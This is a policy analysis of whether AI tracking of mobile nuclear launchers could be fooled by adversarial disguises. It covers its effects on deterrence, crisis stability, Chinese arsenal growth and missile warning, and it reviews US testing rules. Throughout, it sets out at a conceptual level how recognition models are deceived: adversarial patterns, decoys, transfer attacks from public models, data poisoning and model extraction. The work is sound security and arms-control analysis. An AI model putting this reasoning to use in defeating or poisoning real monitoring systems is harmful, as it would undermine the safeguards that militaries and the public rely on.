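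Some of the most relevant experiments test whether people accept a machine's judgment about a military target, though none of them involves missile launchers. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shapes of their wings and tails. Each cadet answered, usually received advice that the researchers said came from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task three years earlier.

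When an AI gave wrong advice on the easier images, cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjustment for differences such as age and skill at the task. Military education may help people resist bad advice, though the study can't show that it caused the difference.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure probably exaggerates their distrust. About half of the 516 cadet trials, or 258, should have involved correct advice, and the researchers counted 229 rejections. The cadets had identified 77 percent of the practice images correctly, so many of the "rejections" probably came from cadets who already had the right answer and kept it.

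Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the researchers described the adviser, AI or human, as extensively tested, compared with 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. The public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is usually sensible, but it could mislead an officer judging a search for missile launchers, because even extensive tests would not have included any disguise the rival was holding in reserve.

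The cadets could also compare the easier images with a guide, but a president who hears that the AI has found all 200 launchers has no similar way to check. The experiment measured only whether people accepted wrong advice, not whether they noticed when the AI had failed to report something, such as a launcher.

Horowitz and Kahn ran an earlier version of the experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. They found that people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, people with a little knowledge relied on it too heavily, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. A head of government who has had a few briefings on AI might well belong to the group with a little knowledge, which seems most at risk of trusting an AI too much.

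Senior officers are closer to the people who would advise that leader. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. Their trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations, so they neither accepted nor rejected AI outright. Their survey answers may differ from what they would do in a nuclear crisis.

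The best evidence about pressure of that kind comes from a wargame. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) had 580 players in 115 teams act as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a crisis with an equally strong rival. Some teams learned that they had a cyberattack that would probably stop the rival from launching its nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Others learned, in nearly identical wording, that the rival had the same cyberattack to use against them. Some teams were told both things, and some were told neither.

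In the more intense of two scenarios, 82 percent of the teams that had the cyberattack and weren't vulnerable used it, as did 92 percent of those that had it and were vulnerable. Just over 30 percent of the teams without the cyberattack included one in their plans anyway. Of the 43 teams that described a counterforce campaign, 39 included the cyberattack. No team without the cyberattack used nuclear weapons, while 21 percent of those that had it and weren't vulnerable did.

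Vulnerability mostly had the opposite effect. Among players whose teams were vulnerable and had no cyberattack of their own, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said this vulnerability made them more restrained about using nuclear weapons. Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in one's own weapon is more dangerous than fear of an adversary's.

The comparison with launcher-tracking AI is loose, since the game was about command systems and the players weren't national leaders. Schneider and colleagues also deliberately made the cyberattack more powerful than a real one was likely to be. Teams that had been told it would probably work had reason to rely on it. The clearest sign of overconfidence is that many teams planned to use a weapon they had not been given.

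### Whether a possible attack is enough to deter

Every nuclear-armed state can now learn from published research that image-recognition models can be fooled. The side hiding its missiles might therefore deter a strike without revealing anything, or even having a countermeasure.

The best argument that an undisclosed attack could deter a first strike is that the searching side can't rule the attack out. No amount of peacetime testing can satisfy a leader who insists on near certainty. The hiding side also reveals nothing, so its rival has no particular pattern to defend against. Wu's first-strike uncertainty works in much the same way.

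The best argument against this is that vague doubts are easy to dismiss. A general can tell the leader that the model has passed every test, while nobody can say how likely an unknown disguise is to work. Most players in Schneider and colleagues' game used their cyberattack even though they knew it might work only briefly. A leader who expects an imminent enemy attack, and so only wants to limit the damage, would hardly be put off by one more way the strike could fall short.

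A possible attack also can't deter leaders who haven't heard of it or don't take it seriously. At one of the RAND workshops in 2017, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could make it possible to track and target an enemy's launchers. Another group, which included a prominent AI researcher, disagreed because it expected states to fool the AI. Geist and Lohn then put the problem to a third workshop, which included defense and State Department officials. The participants suggested attacking the sensors and communications instead and reached no consensus about fooling the AI, possibly because most of them didn't know the technical details. Officials surely know more about AI now, but a president may still hear about a model's accuracy long before its weaknesses.

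The mere possibility of an attack on the AI probably has little effect on the most cautious leaders, who already have other reasons not to strike, or on those who believe war is about to start anyway. It could matter more to a leader whose advisers say that AI has finally made it possible to find the launchers. The wargame suggests that the way advisers describe the problem would also matter, because players tended to discount the limits of their own weapon, but a weakness in their own system made many of them cautious. A warning from the leader's own experts that the enemy may have compromised the AI might therefore do more to prevent a strike than the enemy's own claims.

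## Effects on crises and on the growth of arsenals

A leader considering a disarming strike has to judge whether AI can find the enemy's launchers. The enemy has to make the same judgment with less information, and if it fears that AI can find them, it may put its forces on alert or build more weapons. Alerts affect crisis stability, which is low when either side feels pressure to strike first. New weapons affect arms-race stability, which Loss defines as the absence of incentives to build up a nuclear force. Analysts disagree about whether AI that an enemy might fool helps or harms either kind of stability.

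### The case that unreliable tracking steadies deterrence

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt that AI will undermine nuclear deterrence unless it advances extremely fast. They told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that an attacker would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher and silo and destroy them all at about the same time. Winter-Levy notes that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so the strike would fail if it missed even one submarine.

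They also expect detection to remain probabilistic, because rivals will respond to better sensors. A navy can jam signals, for example, or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Leaders will also have doubts, and Lalwani asks whether a president would believe, without question, that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 percent certainty. If this is right, attacks on the AI make deterrence more stable, because they give a country considering a counterforce strike another doubt that it can't remove.

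However, only a disarming strike requires certainty, and a leader who thinks war has already begun may settle for less. Countermeasures can also arrive late, as they did when the United States was tracking Soviet submarines. Winter-Levy accepts that AI could create another such period of vulnerability, but replies that the attacker would need to find the launchers and silos at the same moment. If submarines and mobile launchers were each vulnerable 10 percent of the time, independently, both would be vulnerable 1 percent of the time, or less than four days a year. But a breakthrough in AI might help with both searches at once, in which case the periods of vulnerability would overlap much more.

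Horowitz adds that a launcher can move while its position is being sent to a weapon and while the weapon is on its way. Fetter and Sankaran's technical findings support both sides of this debate. They find that hundreds of cheap satellites could watch the ground almost continuously, but that a launcher built to look like an ordinary truck would still pass for one.

Bracken (2026) argues in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* that AI, combined with hacked phones, drones and sensors in space, can now track mobile targets that nobody could follow reliably until recently. He compares this to American car insurers' phone apps, which record a customer's speed and route and can tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving. A military tracker that worked this way could recognize a launcher by its routine, so an adversarial pattern on the vehicle's roof wouldn't affect it. But drivers install the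 app voluntarily in return for a discount, and a launcher crew can avoid phone tracking by leaving its phones in the barracks.

Bracken also thinks that no technical advantage lasts long, because rivals copy it or find a counter. If so, the searching side and the hiding side would keep overtaking each other, and deterrence would be somewhat less steady than Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe. In a crisis, each side would have to guess which was ahead.

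### How belief in AI tracking can do harm

The threatened state may do something dangerous even if the AI doesn't work. Geist and Lohn write that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". In a passage from the same study quoted by Government Executive (2018), they also warn that even a modest improvement in combining data about enemy missiles could badly undermine a state's sense of security.

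This argument depends on three claims. First, the threatened state can't inspect its rival's AI, so it has to plan for the possibility that the AI works. Second, it can't rely on promises. Loss and Johnson think states with small arsenals would find it hard to believe an assurance that nobody would use AI to target their nuclear weapons. Third, some of the measures that protect a nuclear force from a first strike also make an accidental or hasty launch more likely. Loss and Johnson agree that this danger is real, even though they think the fear of AI tracking is exaggerated.

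Winter-Levy and Lalwani could be right about the attacker and Geist and Lohn right about the threatened state, because the two states want certainty about opposite outcomes. Suppose the attacker will strike only if it is 99 percent sure of destroying everything, and the threatened state feels safe only if it is 99 percent sure that something will survive. If both put the chance of a successful strike anywhere between 1 and 99 percent, the attacker holds back but the threatened state is still alarmed. An attack on the AI that lowered the chance from 90 to 30 percent would therefore not reassure the state that carried it out, though it would deter many more leaders from striking.

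Geist and Lohn suggest that a nearly effective tracking system might be more dangerous than one that already works. One possible reason is that a state whose rival can clearly disarm it may avoid confrontations, while a state that expects to lose most of its missiles still has reason to scatter or fire them early, and its rival is still tempted to destroy the ones it can find. If so, a partly successful attack on the AI could increase the danger by turning a working system into a nearly effective one.

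States don't always respond to vulnerability with risky measures, though. China seems to have been content with its deterrent for decades, even though Wu's calculations suggest that it couldn't count on being able to retaliate. Participants in the first RAND workshop for Geist and Lohn's study suggested that every destabilizing technology has a stabilizing counter. Horowitz points out that leaders want to keep control over nuclear use and that militaries want systems that work, so predictions of reckless automation often assume that states will ignore their own interests. These are good reasons to expect restraint in ordinary years, but weaker reasons to expect it at the height of a severe crisis.

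Horowitz thinks that the optimists and the pessimists could each be right at different times, as people first trust AI too much for its performance and later too little. He expects the risks that states take with AI to depend on how confident they are in their ability to retaliate. A state with secure submarines has little reason to let a machine make decisions, while a state that feels highly vulnerable, such as North Korea or even Pakistan, might be more tempted. He presents this as a prediction from theory, since there is hardly any evidence yet about AI in nuclear forces.

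### Whether a large AI lead could outrun countermeasures

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. A state with a large AI lead could automate most of the engineering work and cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. It could then build radar satellites, underwater drones and interceptors all at once, while its rival still paid the old prices for missiles and countermeasures.

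The argument uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralizing it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so building missiles is cheaper. If AI reduced the interceptor's price to $100,000, building interceptors would be cheaper. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and Pimpale forecasts a tenfold one, which would leave the missile and the interceptor at the same price.

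Even a tenfold cost reduction would be hard to achieve by automating office work. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their budgets on research and development and another 21 to 22 percent on sales and administration. If AI eliminated both expenses, total costs would fall by about half at one company and two-thirds at the other. To reach a tenfold reduction, the companies would also have to cut the cost of building and launching rockets to between a fifth and a third of its present level.

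Pimpale expects savings there too. Star trackers, which satellites use to work out which way they are pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although their parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price pays for testing and development. Pimpale expects larger savings on military hardware, because security rules and paperwork make it more expensive than comparable civilian products. A tenfold reduction is therefore conceivable, but the accounts alone don't establish it.

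Even with cheaper satellites, the searching side would still have to recognize a launcher. A country with a large AI lead would probably have better recognition models and could retrain them faster, which would make patterns designed to exploit a model's mistakes less effective. This lead would help less against a plywood copy that looks identical to a real launcher, and not at all against a launcher in a tunnel. If a $50,000 decoy draws one $1 million missile, the missile would have to become 20 times cheaper before the hiding side lost its cost advantage.

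The hiding side would also see much of this coming, because nobody can launch thousands of satellites in secret. It would then have time to respond, unless AI progress is so fast that the satellites are working before it can. Lalwani accepts that very rapid progress could change the conclusions about deterrence. Bracken's view that every advance soon meets a counter fairly describes competition between states with similar technology, but Pimpale asks what happens when their technology is no longer similar.

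Pimpale expects the damage to begin before any of these projects is finished. States that merely think AI will weaken their deterrent have reason to enlarge their arsenals and rely on faster launch decisions. They might also try to slow the leading state by disrupting its chip supply, poisoning its training data or sabotaging its AI development. Pimpale thinks this would work only if the lagging state acted early, so that state has a reason to start a confrontation while the danger is still hypothetical.

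### What a threatened state might do

North Korea, the case Loss examines, illustrates what the choices might be. Suppose its leaders come to believe that American AI can follow the country's launchers after they leave their bases.

They could build more launchers and warheads. The table extends the earlier calculation for independent misses to a force that doubles in size twice.

| Number of launchers | Chance that none survives if the search destroys 95% | Chance that none survives if the search destroys 99% |
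|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 40 | 13% | 67% |
| 80 | 2% | 45% |

Doubling the number of missile launchers is a good investment if the rival's search is mediocre, but it helps much less if the search is excellent. If the rival's AI has learned to recognize that type of launcher, adding more of them may barely help. A worried state would do better to add a different kind of weapon, such as a submarine. Either way, the expansion takes years, and the rival may respond with more satellites and warheads.

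Raising the alert level is quicker. The launchers would leave their bases earlier in a crisis, with their warheads already attached. This would protect them from a surprise attack on the bases, but American satellites would see them leave and might record their disguises. An American president could see their departure as preparation for an attack. The fear of AI tracking would then have helped create a situation in which, as Loss and Johnson warn, leaders might consider an imperfect counterforce capability good enough, especially if they were overconfident about missile defense.

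Keeping warheads with the missile units also makes theft, accidents and unauthorized use more likely. A government that stores its warheads in pieces, as North Korea may do, has to make several decisions before anyone can fire one. If it sends complete weapons to 50 places, it has to rely on the crews not to fire them without orders.

A state could instead plan to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after its sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. Finding the launchers would then do the attacker little good, because the missiles would already be gone. However, this plan leaves the state's leader little time to decide. If an incoming missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and the state needs three minutes to detect it, five to confirm it and another five for launcher crews to fire, the leader has 17 minutes. Pimpale describes submarine-launched missiles on a low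 trajectory that could cover 2,000 kilometers in ten minutes. Their warheads would land before the state could fire, because detection, confirmation and firing alone would take 13 minutes.

If there might be no time to consult the leader, the leader can authorize local commanders in advance to fire under certain conditions, such as losing contact with the capital. This also allows launch crews to stay off the radio, which makes them harder to find. But each crew with that authority adds to the risk of a mistaken launch. If each of 200 crews had an independent 0.1 percent chance of wrongly firing during a crisis, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 18 percent (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰).

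North Korean crews might find an attack especially hard to interpret because many of their missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Even if the United States hunted the launchers only to stop conventional missiles from hitting South Korea, the crews would see the same drones and explosions as in an attempt to destroy the nuclear force. If their orders allowed them to fire when the nuclear force came under attack, a conventional campaign could set off a nuclear response that neither government intended.

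Analysts often describe this pressure as "use them or lose them", which makes firing early sound more attractive than it is. A North Korean leader who fires nuclear missiles at the United States can expect to be destroyed, while one who waits may see the crisis end peacefully. Waiting is the better choice unless an attack seems almost certain or firing first might stop it. Delegating launch authority in advance or planning to launch on warning is easier because neither requires the leader to choose war, but these measures also carry much of the risk of an accident.

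As a response to American counterforce and missile defense, Russia planned Status-6, now called Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would carry a huge warhead to the American coast. It revealed the plans in 2015. Geist and Lohn see the drone as a way to use AI to protect retaliation, because it would need to operate largely on its own. At the 100 kilometers an hour they suggest, it would take more than four days to cover its claimed maximum range of 10,000 kilometers. It would therefore be a poor weapon for a surprise attack, and nobody would have to make a decision about it in minutes. But nobody would be aboard to deal with a malfunction. Horowitz reports that outsiders still disagree about whether the system exists.

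### Why an untested disguise may not relieve the pressure

A state that can fool the tracking AI might be able to forgo these measures, but only if it trusted the disguise to work. Suppose North Korea believes there is a 50 percent chance that the United States could destroy all its launchers. Its engineers have designed a pattern that works on their own models, and they estimate a 60 percent chance that it would also work on the American one. If a working pattern would save at least one launcher, the chance of losing them all falls from 50 to 20 percent (0.5 × 0.4).

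That risk is much lower but still terrible. To reduce it to 1 percent, the leaders would need to be 98 percent confident in the pattern, and the hiding side cannot be that confident without seeing the American model's output. A sensible leader would therefore use the pattern but also keep the launchers on alert, and the searching side, which may not know about the pattern, would see only the alert.

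Physical protection has an advantage over deception because a state can check that it is in place. A general can count new warheads and walk through a new tunnel, but can't check whether an American system has labeled a missile launcher in a satellite image as a truck. Even a disguise that would have worked perfectly may therefore do little to reassure the state using it, unless that state trusts its deception more than the evidence justifies. Geist's argument that AI favors deception might encourage such overconfidence.

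The pressure is lower when the state can test its disguise against several kinds of sensor that it operates itself. China can use its own radar satellites to learn what its launchers look like from space. It still can't learn how an American model would classify the images, but it can find out whether they contain enough information for anyone to recognize a launcher. North Korea has much less ability to run such tests.

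### Chinese fears and the nuclear buildup

On November 23, 2026, *The New York Times* reported on a review by Chris Buckley, its chief China correspondent, of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. According to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026), military researchers in these studies worry that AI will help American forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, told the newspaper that the risks greatly concern the Chinese government.

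Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Science predicted that AI could shorten American nuclear decision-making from between 15 and 30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". That figure is for how long the United States would take to decide, not how long Chinese leaders would have to respond, and a missile would take as long to arrive as it does now.

The prediction would matter a great deal for mobile launchers if it came true. Suppose a launcher moves at 40 kilometers an hour, the searching side loses sight of it when the decision process begins, and the missile flight takes 30 minutes. With a 30-minute decision, the launcher could be up to 40 kilometers away when the warhead arrives. With a 90-second decision, it could be only 21 kilometers away, so the area to attack would be nearly three-quarters smaller. That area would also be about half the size of the area after a 15-minute decision.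 But leaders would have to give up nearly all their time for checking, which would make them much easier to deceive.

The studies show that Chinese specialists take the threat seriously, but an article in a military journal isn't government policy, and its author may have reasons to emphasize American strength. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) also reports that Chinese experts fear AI could weaken nuclear deterrence and intensify arms races, while China pursues similar capabilities itself.

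Hui Zhang estimates in *China's Nuclear Buildup* (2026) that China's arsenal has grown from about 290 warheads in 2019 to about 620 now, and the Pentagon expects it to exceed 1,000 by 2030. The United States and Russia each have around 1,800 deployed warheads, according to figures Stanciuc cites. China has built some 320 silos in three desert fields since 2020, and the Pentagon says China has begun to build a launch-on-warning capability. The Chinese government says it keeps its forces at the minimum level national security requires and will never use nuclear weapons first.

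AI did not cause most of China's nuclear buildup, but it seems to have added to an older fear. Hui Zhang, drawing on Chinese-language sources, argues that the main motive was fear that American counterforce and missile defenses would prevent China from retaliating. Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary after 2011, and its leaders set the scale of the new force during the military reforms of 2015–16, before the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017. In 2018, a scholar at China's National Defense University warned that precise conventional weapons could threaten nuclear forces, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

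The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that international experts disagree about whether China's nuclear buildup is a response to new military threats or has other motives. Hui Zhang expects the extent of the buildup to depend heavily on which counterforce capabilities and missile defenses the United States develops, so AI could still influence what China builds next.

The silos are an odd response to better tracking because satellites can easily find them. They make more sense if China intends to launch on warning or wants to make an attacker use up warheads. At two warheads per silo, attacking all 320 would take 640, more than a third of the deployed American total. American intelligence says that only a third of the silos at the new bases hold missiles, according to Liang (2026). If an attacker couldn't tell which ones, it would have to use more than 400 of those warheads on empty silos.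 The empty silos would then work as decoys even if a recognition model correctly identified every silo, because the attacker still wouldn't know which ones held missiles.

The reliance on warning is more worrying because a launch based on a false report would be a first strike in practice, even if the government that ordered it believed in no first use.

### Deceiving the AI that watches for missiles

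As more states plan to launch on warning, the reliability of their warning systems matters more. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how AI is entering the American warning system, which already detects and tracks launches semi-automatically. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to decide whether it is likely to be a missile. The software is meant to remove false tracks before they distract operators. A Pentagon technology office has also announced plans to combine satellite, radar and other data and look for connections that analysts might miss.

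These uses could make warning safer. Agahi suggests that AI could recognize faulty sensors, which have caused several past false alarms, and Horowitz notes that faster detection would give leaders more time to think. But a model trained to discard false tracks can also discard a real one. An attacker might try to make its missiles look like whatever the software has learned to ignore, just as a launcher crew tries to make its vehicle look like a truck.

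Training data is even scarcer for missile warning than for launchers. Recordings exist of missile tests but not of a large nuclear attack, so developers have to simulate one. But a missile's exhaust is extremely hot and bright, and no printed pattern will hide it. An enemy would probably find it easier to tamper with the data or send false signals than to disguise the missile as it climbs.

In *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, Avin and Amadae (2019) consider adversarial examples a new weakness in any nuclear system that uses machine learning. They expect militaries to guard the core command systems well and to be reluctant to automate them. They worry more about peripheral systems, such as satellites that relay images and simulators that planners use to test strategies, because these are more likely to use machine learning and are less secure.

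An attacker planning a disarming strike would want the target's warning system to miss it. A state's reasons for causing a false alarm in a rival that might respond with nuclear weapons are less obvious. It might do so to teach the rival's operators to ignore alarms. A terrorist group or another government might also cause a false alarm in the hope of starting a war between two other states. These possibilities can affect a state's decisions even if it thinks they are unlikely.

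Suppose a warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one in 10,000 days without an attack. The table shows the alarms to expect over a million days under different assumptions. In the last row, an enemy deceives the system on 5 percent of the days without an attack.

| Situation | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime, one attack per million days | 1 | 100 | 1% |
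| Severe crisis, a 1% chance of attack each day | 9,900 | 99 | 99% |
| The same crisis, with deliberate deception | 9,900 | About 49,600 | 17% |

In peacetime, an officer should assume that an alarm is wrong, but in a severe crisis the same alarm is almost certainly right unless someone is deceiving the system. A leader who learns that deception is possible therefore has good reason to wait. Such doubt is mostly stabilizing when a country is searching for launchers, because it can simply decide not to strike. A leader facing an alarm can't avoid the decision so easily, since waiting may mean losing their own missiles.

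The best-known false alarm shows the value of officers who question warning systems. In 1983, a Soviet system that didn't use machine learning reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it had malfunctioned. Horowitz worries that an officer in Petrov's position might trust an AI too much to question it, or that a military confident in its AI might employ fewer people to monitor it.

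People who rely on machines also miss events that the machine doesn't flag. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people monitored events with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse, partly for this reason. In missile warning, the missed event would be an attack. Horowitz suggests that trusting a good system slightly less than it deserves may be a useful protection, though it is hard to see how a military could train its officers to distrust a system by the right amount.

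Attacks on the AI that searches for launchers could also accidentally disrupt missile warning. Avin and Amadae describe "entangled" systems, which serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If a hiding side jams a satellite to protect its launchers, and the satellite also relays missile warnings, the searching side may conclude that a nuclear attack has begun and that the enemy is trying to blind it. Breaking into the network to alter images carries the same risk. Disguising a truck doesn't involve tampering with the searching side's systems, so it is much safer in a crisis, even if it is less likely to work.

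A recent incident shows how an AI error can reach military commanders without any deception. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), citing CNN's reporting, describes how an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model in spring 2026 to prepare an intelligence report on a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The report said the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and American forces prepared to intercept it. Officials called off the operation after finding that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

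CNN's account came from four anonymous sources, one of whom said that the report "almost started a war". Boarding a ship would have been a serious provocation, but it isn't clear that China would have responded with force, and nobody has described a nuclear alert. The officials also had time that a missile-warning officer would not have. Intercepting a ship is slow enough that they could check the cargo before anyone went aboard.

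Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that AI in nuclear operations is currently a lower priority for the Pentagon than uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. China agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must control nuclear weapons, which they consider modest progress. Both points are somewhat reassuring about the risk of a machine launching missiles by itself, but they don't address the risk of a person acting on intelligence that an AI got wrong. People were in charge throughout the incident with the Chinese ship, for example, and still prepared to board it.

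## How military planners weigh the risk

Planners have to decide how much effort to spend on protecting an AI from deception, although nobody knows how likely the deception is to work. Zhang and colleagues at RAND suggest starting with how the AI supports the mission and how well it has to perform. The planner then asks whether the opponent wants to interfere, what it could plausibly do to change the AI's output, and what that would cost. The last question is what the AI's owner could do in response, and at what cost.

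The table applies these questions both to an ordinary battlefield model that picks out supply trucks in drone video and to a search for launchers before a disarming strike.

| | Search for supply trucks | Search for nuclear launchers |
|---|---|---|
| **Performance the mission needs** | Finding most of the trucks is enough | The search has to find practically every launcher |
| **Opponent's wish to interfere** | Moderate, since it can replace trucks | Very strong, since its deterrent depends on the launchers |
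| **What the opponent could do** | Try a disguise, see whether losses fall, and improve it | Prepare a disguise in secret, with almost no feedback |
| **Cost to the opponent** | High, because it has thousands of trucks and must keep changing the disguise | Low, because it has few launchers and may need the disguise only once |
| **Remedy for the searching side** | Retrain the model after the first failures | Retrain the model if anyone notices the failure in time |

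Zhang and colleagues judge most attacks that hide objects to be infeasible, and part of their argument also applies to launchers. Printed patterns have mostly failed on moving vehicles, and secrecy about the target model makes attacks harder still. Their argument about cost applies less well. They doubt that an adversary would keep repainting a patch the size of a football field if the other side could spot it within a few days, but a launcher's disguise may only have to last that long. If a set of reflectors costs $10,000, equipping 10,000 supply trucks would cost $100 million, and the army would have to pay again whenever the enemy retrained its model. Equipping 200 launchers once would cost $2 million, which even a poor nuclear-armed state can afford.

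A planner could therefore think the adversarial attack is unlikely to succeed and still refuse to base a disarming strike on the AI. A search meant only to limit damage is closer to the supply-truck case, because the mission can succeed despite some misses.

### The comparison with electronic warfare

Zhang and colleagues think the contest between radar and jamming in the Second World War is a reasonable guide to fielding AI that an enemy may be able to fool. They stress how fast a military recognizes that the enemy has defeated a system, takes that system off the battlefield, and issues a new one.

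A launcher-search model that the enemy has fooled still produces a list of detections that looks normal, so someone has to tell the commander to stop relying on the model, a step that is easy to forget.

Suppose the hiding side introduces a new disguise every 60 days, and the searching side takes 15 days to notice it and replace its model. Over a long war, the disguises work a quarter of the time. If the searching side cuts its delay to five days, they work only a twelfth of the time. But if the hiding side introduces a new disguise at the start of a nuclear crisis, the shorter delay doesn't help with a strike in the first five days, because the searching side is still using the old model.

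The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Pentagon, has made speed the main theme of its AI strategy. In its January memorandum, the department calls for "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt" and for deploying the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. This should help the military replace a model that an adversary has learned to fool, but it does much less to help anyone notice that the model has been fooled. Even if no one notices, a new model might happen not to share the old one's weakness.

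Relying on public models could also help the side hiding its missiles, because it could download the same backbone and design a transfer attack more easily.

### American rules on testing

The most specific public rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers two kinds of testing for AI systems. Operational tests check whether a system does its job in realistic conditions, and live-fire tests check whether it survives attack and has the intended effect on its targets. Live-fire tests "must" include data poisoning and evasion, the manual's term for deceiving a model, but testing of the AI model itself only "may" include its performance under adversarial attack.

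The manual applies even to highly secret programs, but it leaves testers some judgment about what suits each system, so outsiders can't tell whether a launcher-search model would have to be tested against the full set of attacks. The manual was still on the Department of War's official list of rules, *DoW Issuances*, in July 2026.

Testers also have to keep a set of data that the developers never see, including examples unlike the training data. This is good practice, but when images are scarce, it leaves developers with even fewer for training. If the Pentagon had 100 launcher images and reserved 30 for testers, developers would have only 70. Even a perfect score on the 30 would not rule out a model that misses one launcher in ten, since such a model would get all 30 right about 4 percent of the time (0.9³⁰).

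The manual excludes generative AI, so it doesn't cover the chatbots and similar models that are meant to enter service within 30 days under the January strategy. Its glossary defines "extraction", one of the attacks that live-fire tests must include, as retrieving information from data using AI, which is a normal use of the technology. In the 2025 taxonomy of attacks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US standards agency, model extraction means stealing a model by studying its answers. A tester who followed the manual's glossary could overlook this theft, which gives the attacker something close to white-box access, although the manual's separate entry on "interrogation" covers part of the problem.

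NIST's taxonomy and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) are both voluntary guidance. The guidebook supports the tests that engineers run while building a system. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has also funded work on these attacks through two programs. GARD developed defenses against deception, and SABER, which came later, set out to build a team that attacks the military's own battlefield AI. Neither program requires the people in charge of a fielded system to use its results.

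A separate rule, Directive 3000.09, governs autonomous weapons. The 2023 version helps ensure that they are "suitably robust to adversarial manipulation", according to a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). But the directive may not apply to a model that only gives analysts a list of possible launchers, because such a model may not count as a weapon.

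Gallego was worried because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, had just ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The memorandum doesn't expressly require the Pentagon to keep the passage on manipulation, but it does require national security AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines robustness to include performance outside the conditions a system's designers intended. On a plain reading, that would cover a launcher in an unfamiliar disguise.

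The memorandum also calls for standard test methods within 120 days and for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Agencies will publish the methods only "where appropriate", and a classified annex will cover sensitive issues, so the rules that matter most for nuclear targeting may never become public.

Congress has addressed the problem partly as one of computer security. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires a Pentagon-wide AI security policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The policy must cover risks such as data poisoning, counterfeit parts and unauthorized access. Those provisions could make it harder to corrupt the training images or steal the model, but a crew can bolt reflectors to a launcher without doing either.

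### Who carries out the tests

In May 2025, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) ordered the office, which oversees operational and live-fire testing, to drop every function that the law didn't require. The order cut its staff from 94 people to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025). The military services still run their own tests. Former officials told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer.

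A year later, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by GAO, the government's audit agency, found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 weapon programs on its 2025 list. Even if every employee oversaw programs, each would have almost four, compared with fewer than two before the cuts. Staff told the auditors that they had more work than they could handle and that some programs were outside their expertise. A halt to a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months, and a loss of secure workspace made it harder to oversee classified programs. The loss of workspace would matter for a launcher search, which would almost certainly be classified.

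The testing office, DOT&E, has called for the Pentagon to recruit and keep more people with AI skills. The January strategy, however, lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the Pentagon must remove "blockers". It also creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. The law requires some operational and live-fire testing, but the manual's list of attacks on AI is Pentagon policy, so the board might be able to waive it.

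### Human control of nuclear decisions

Officials have been much clearer about who may launch a nuclear weapon than about how AI may help choose its target. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense act that would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The draft omits a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed eight days earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A president could therefore personally order a disarming strike based on an AI's inaccurate list of launchers without violating the draft's ban.

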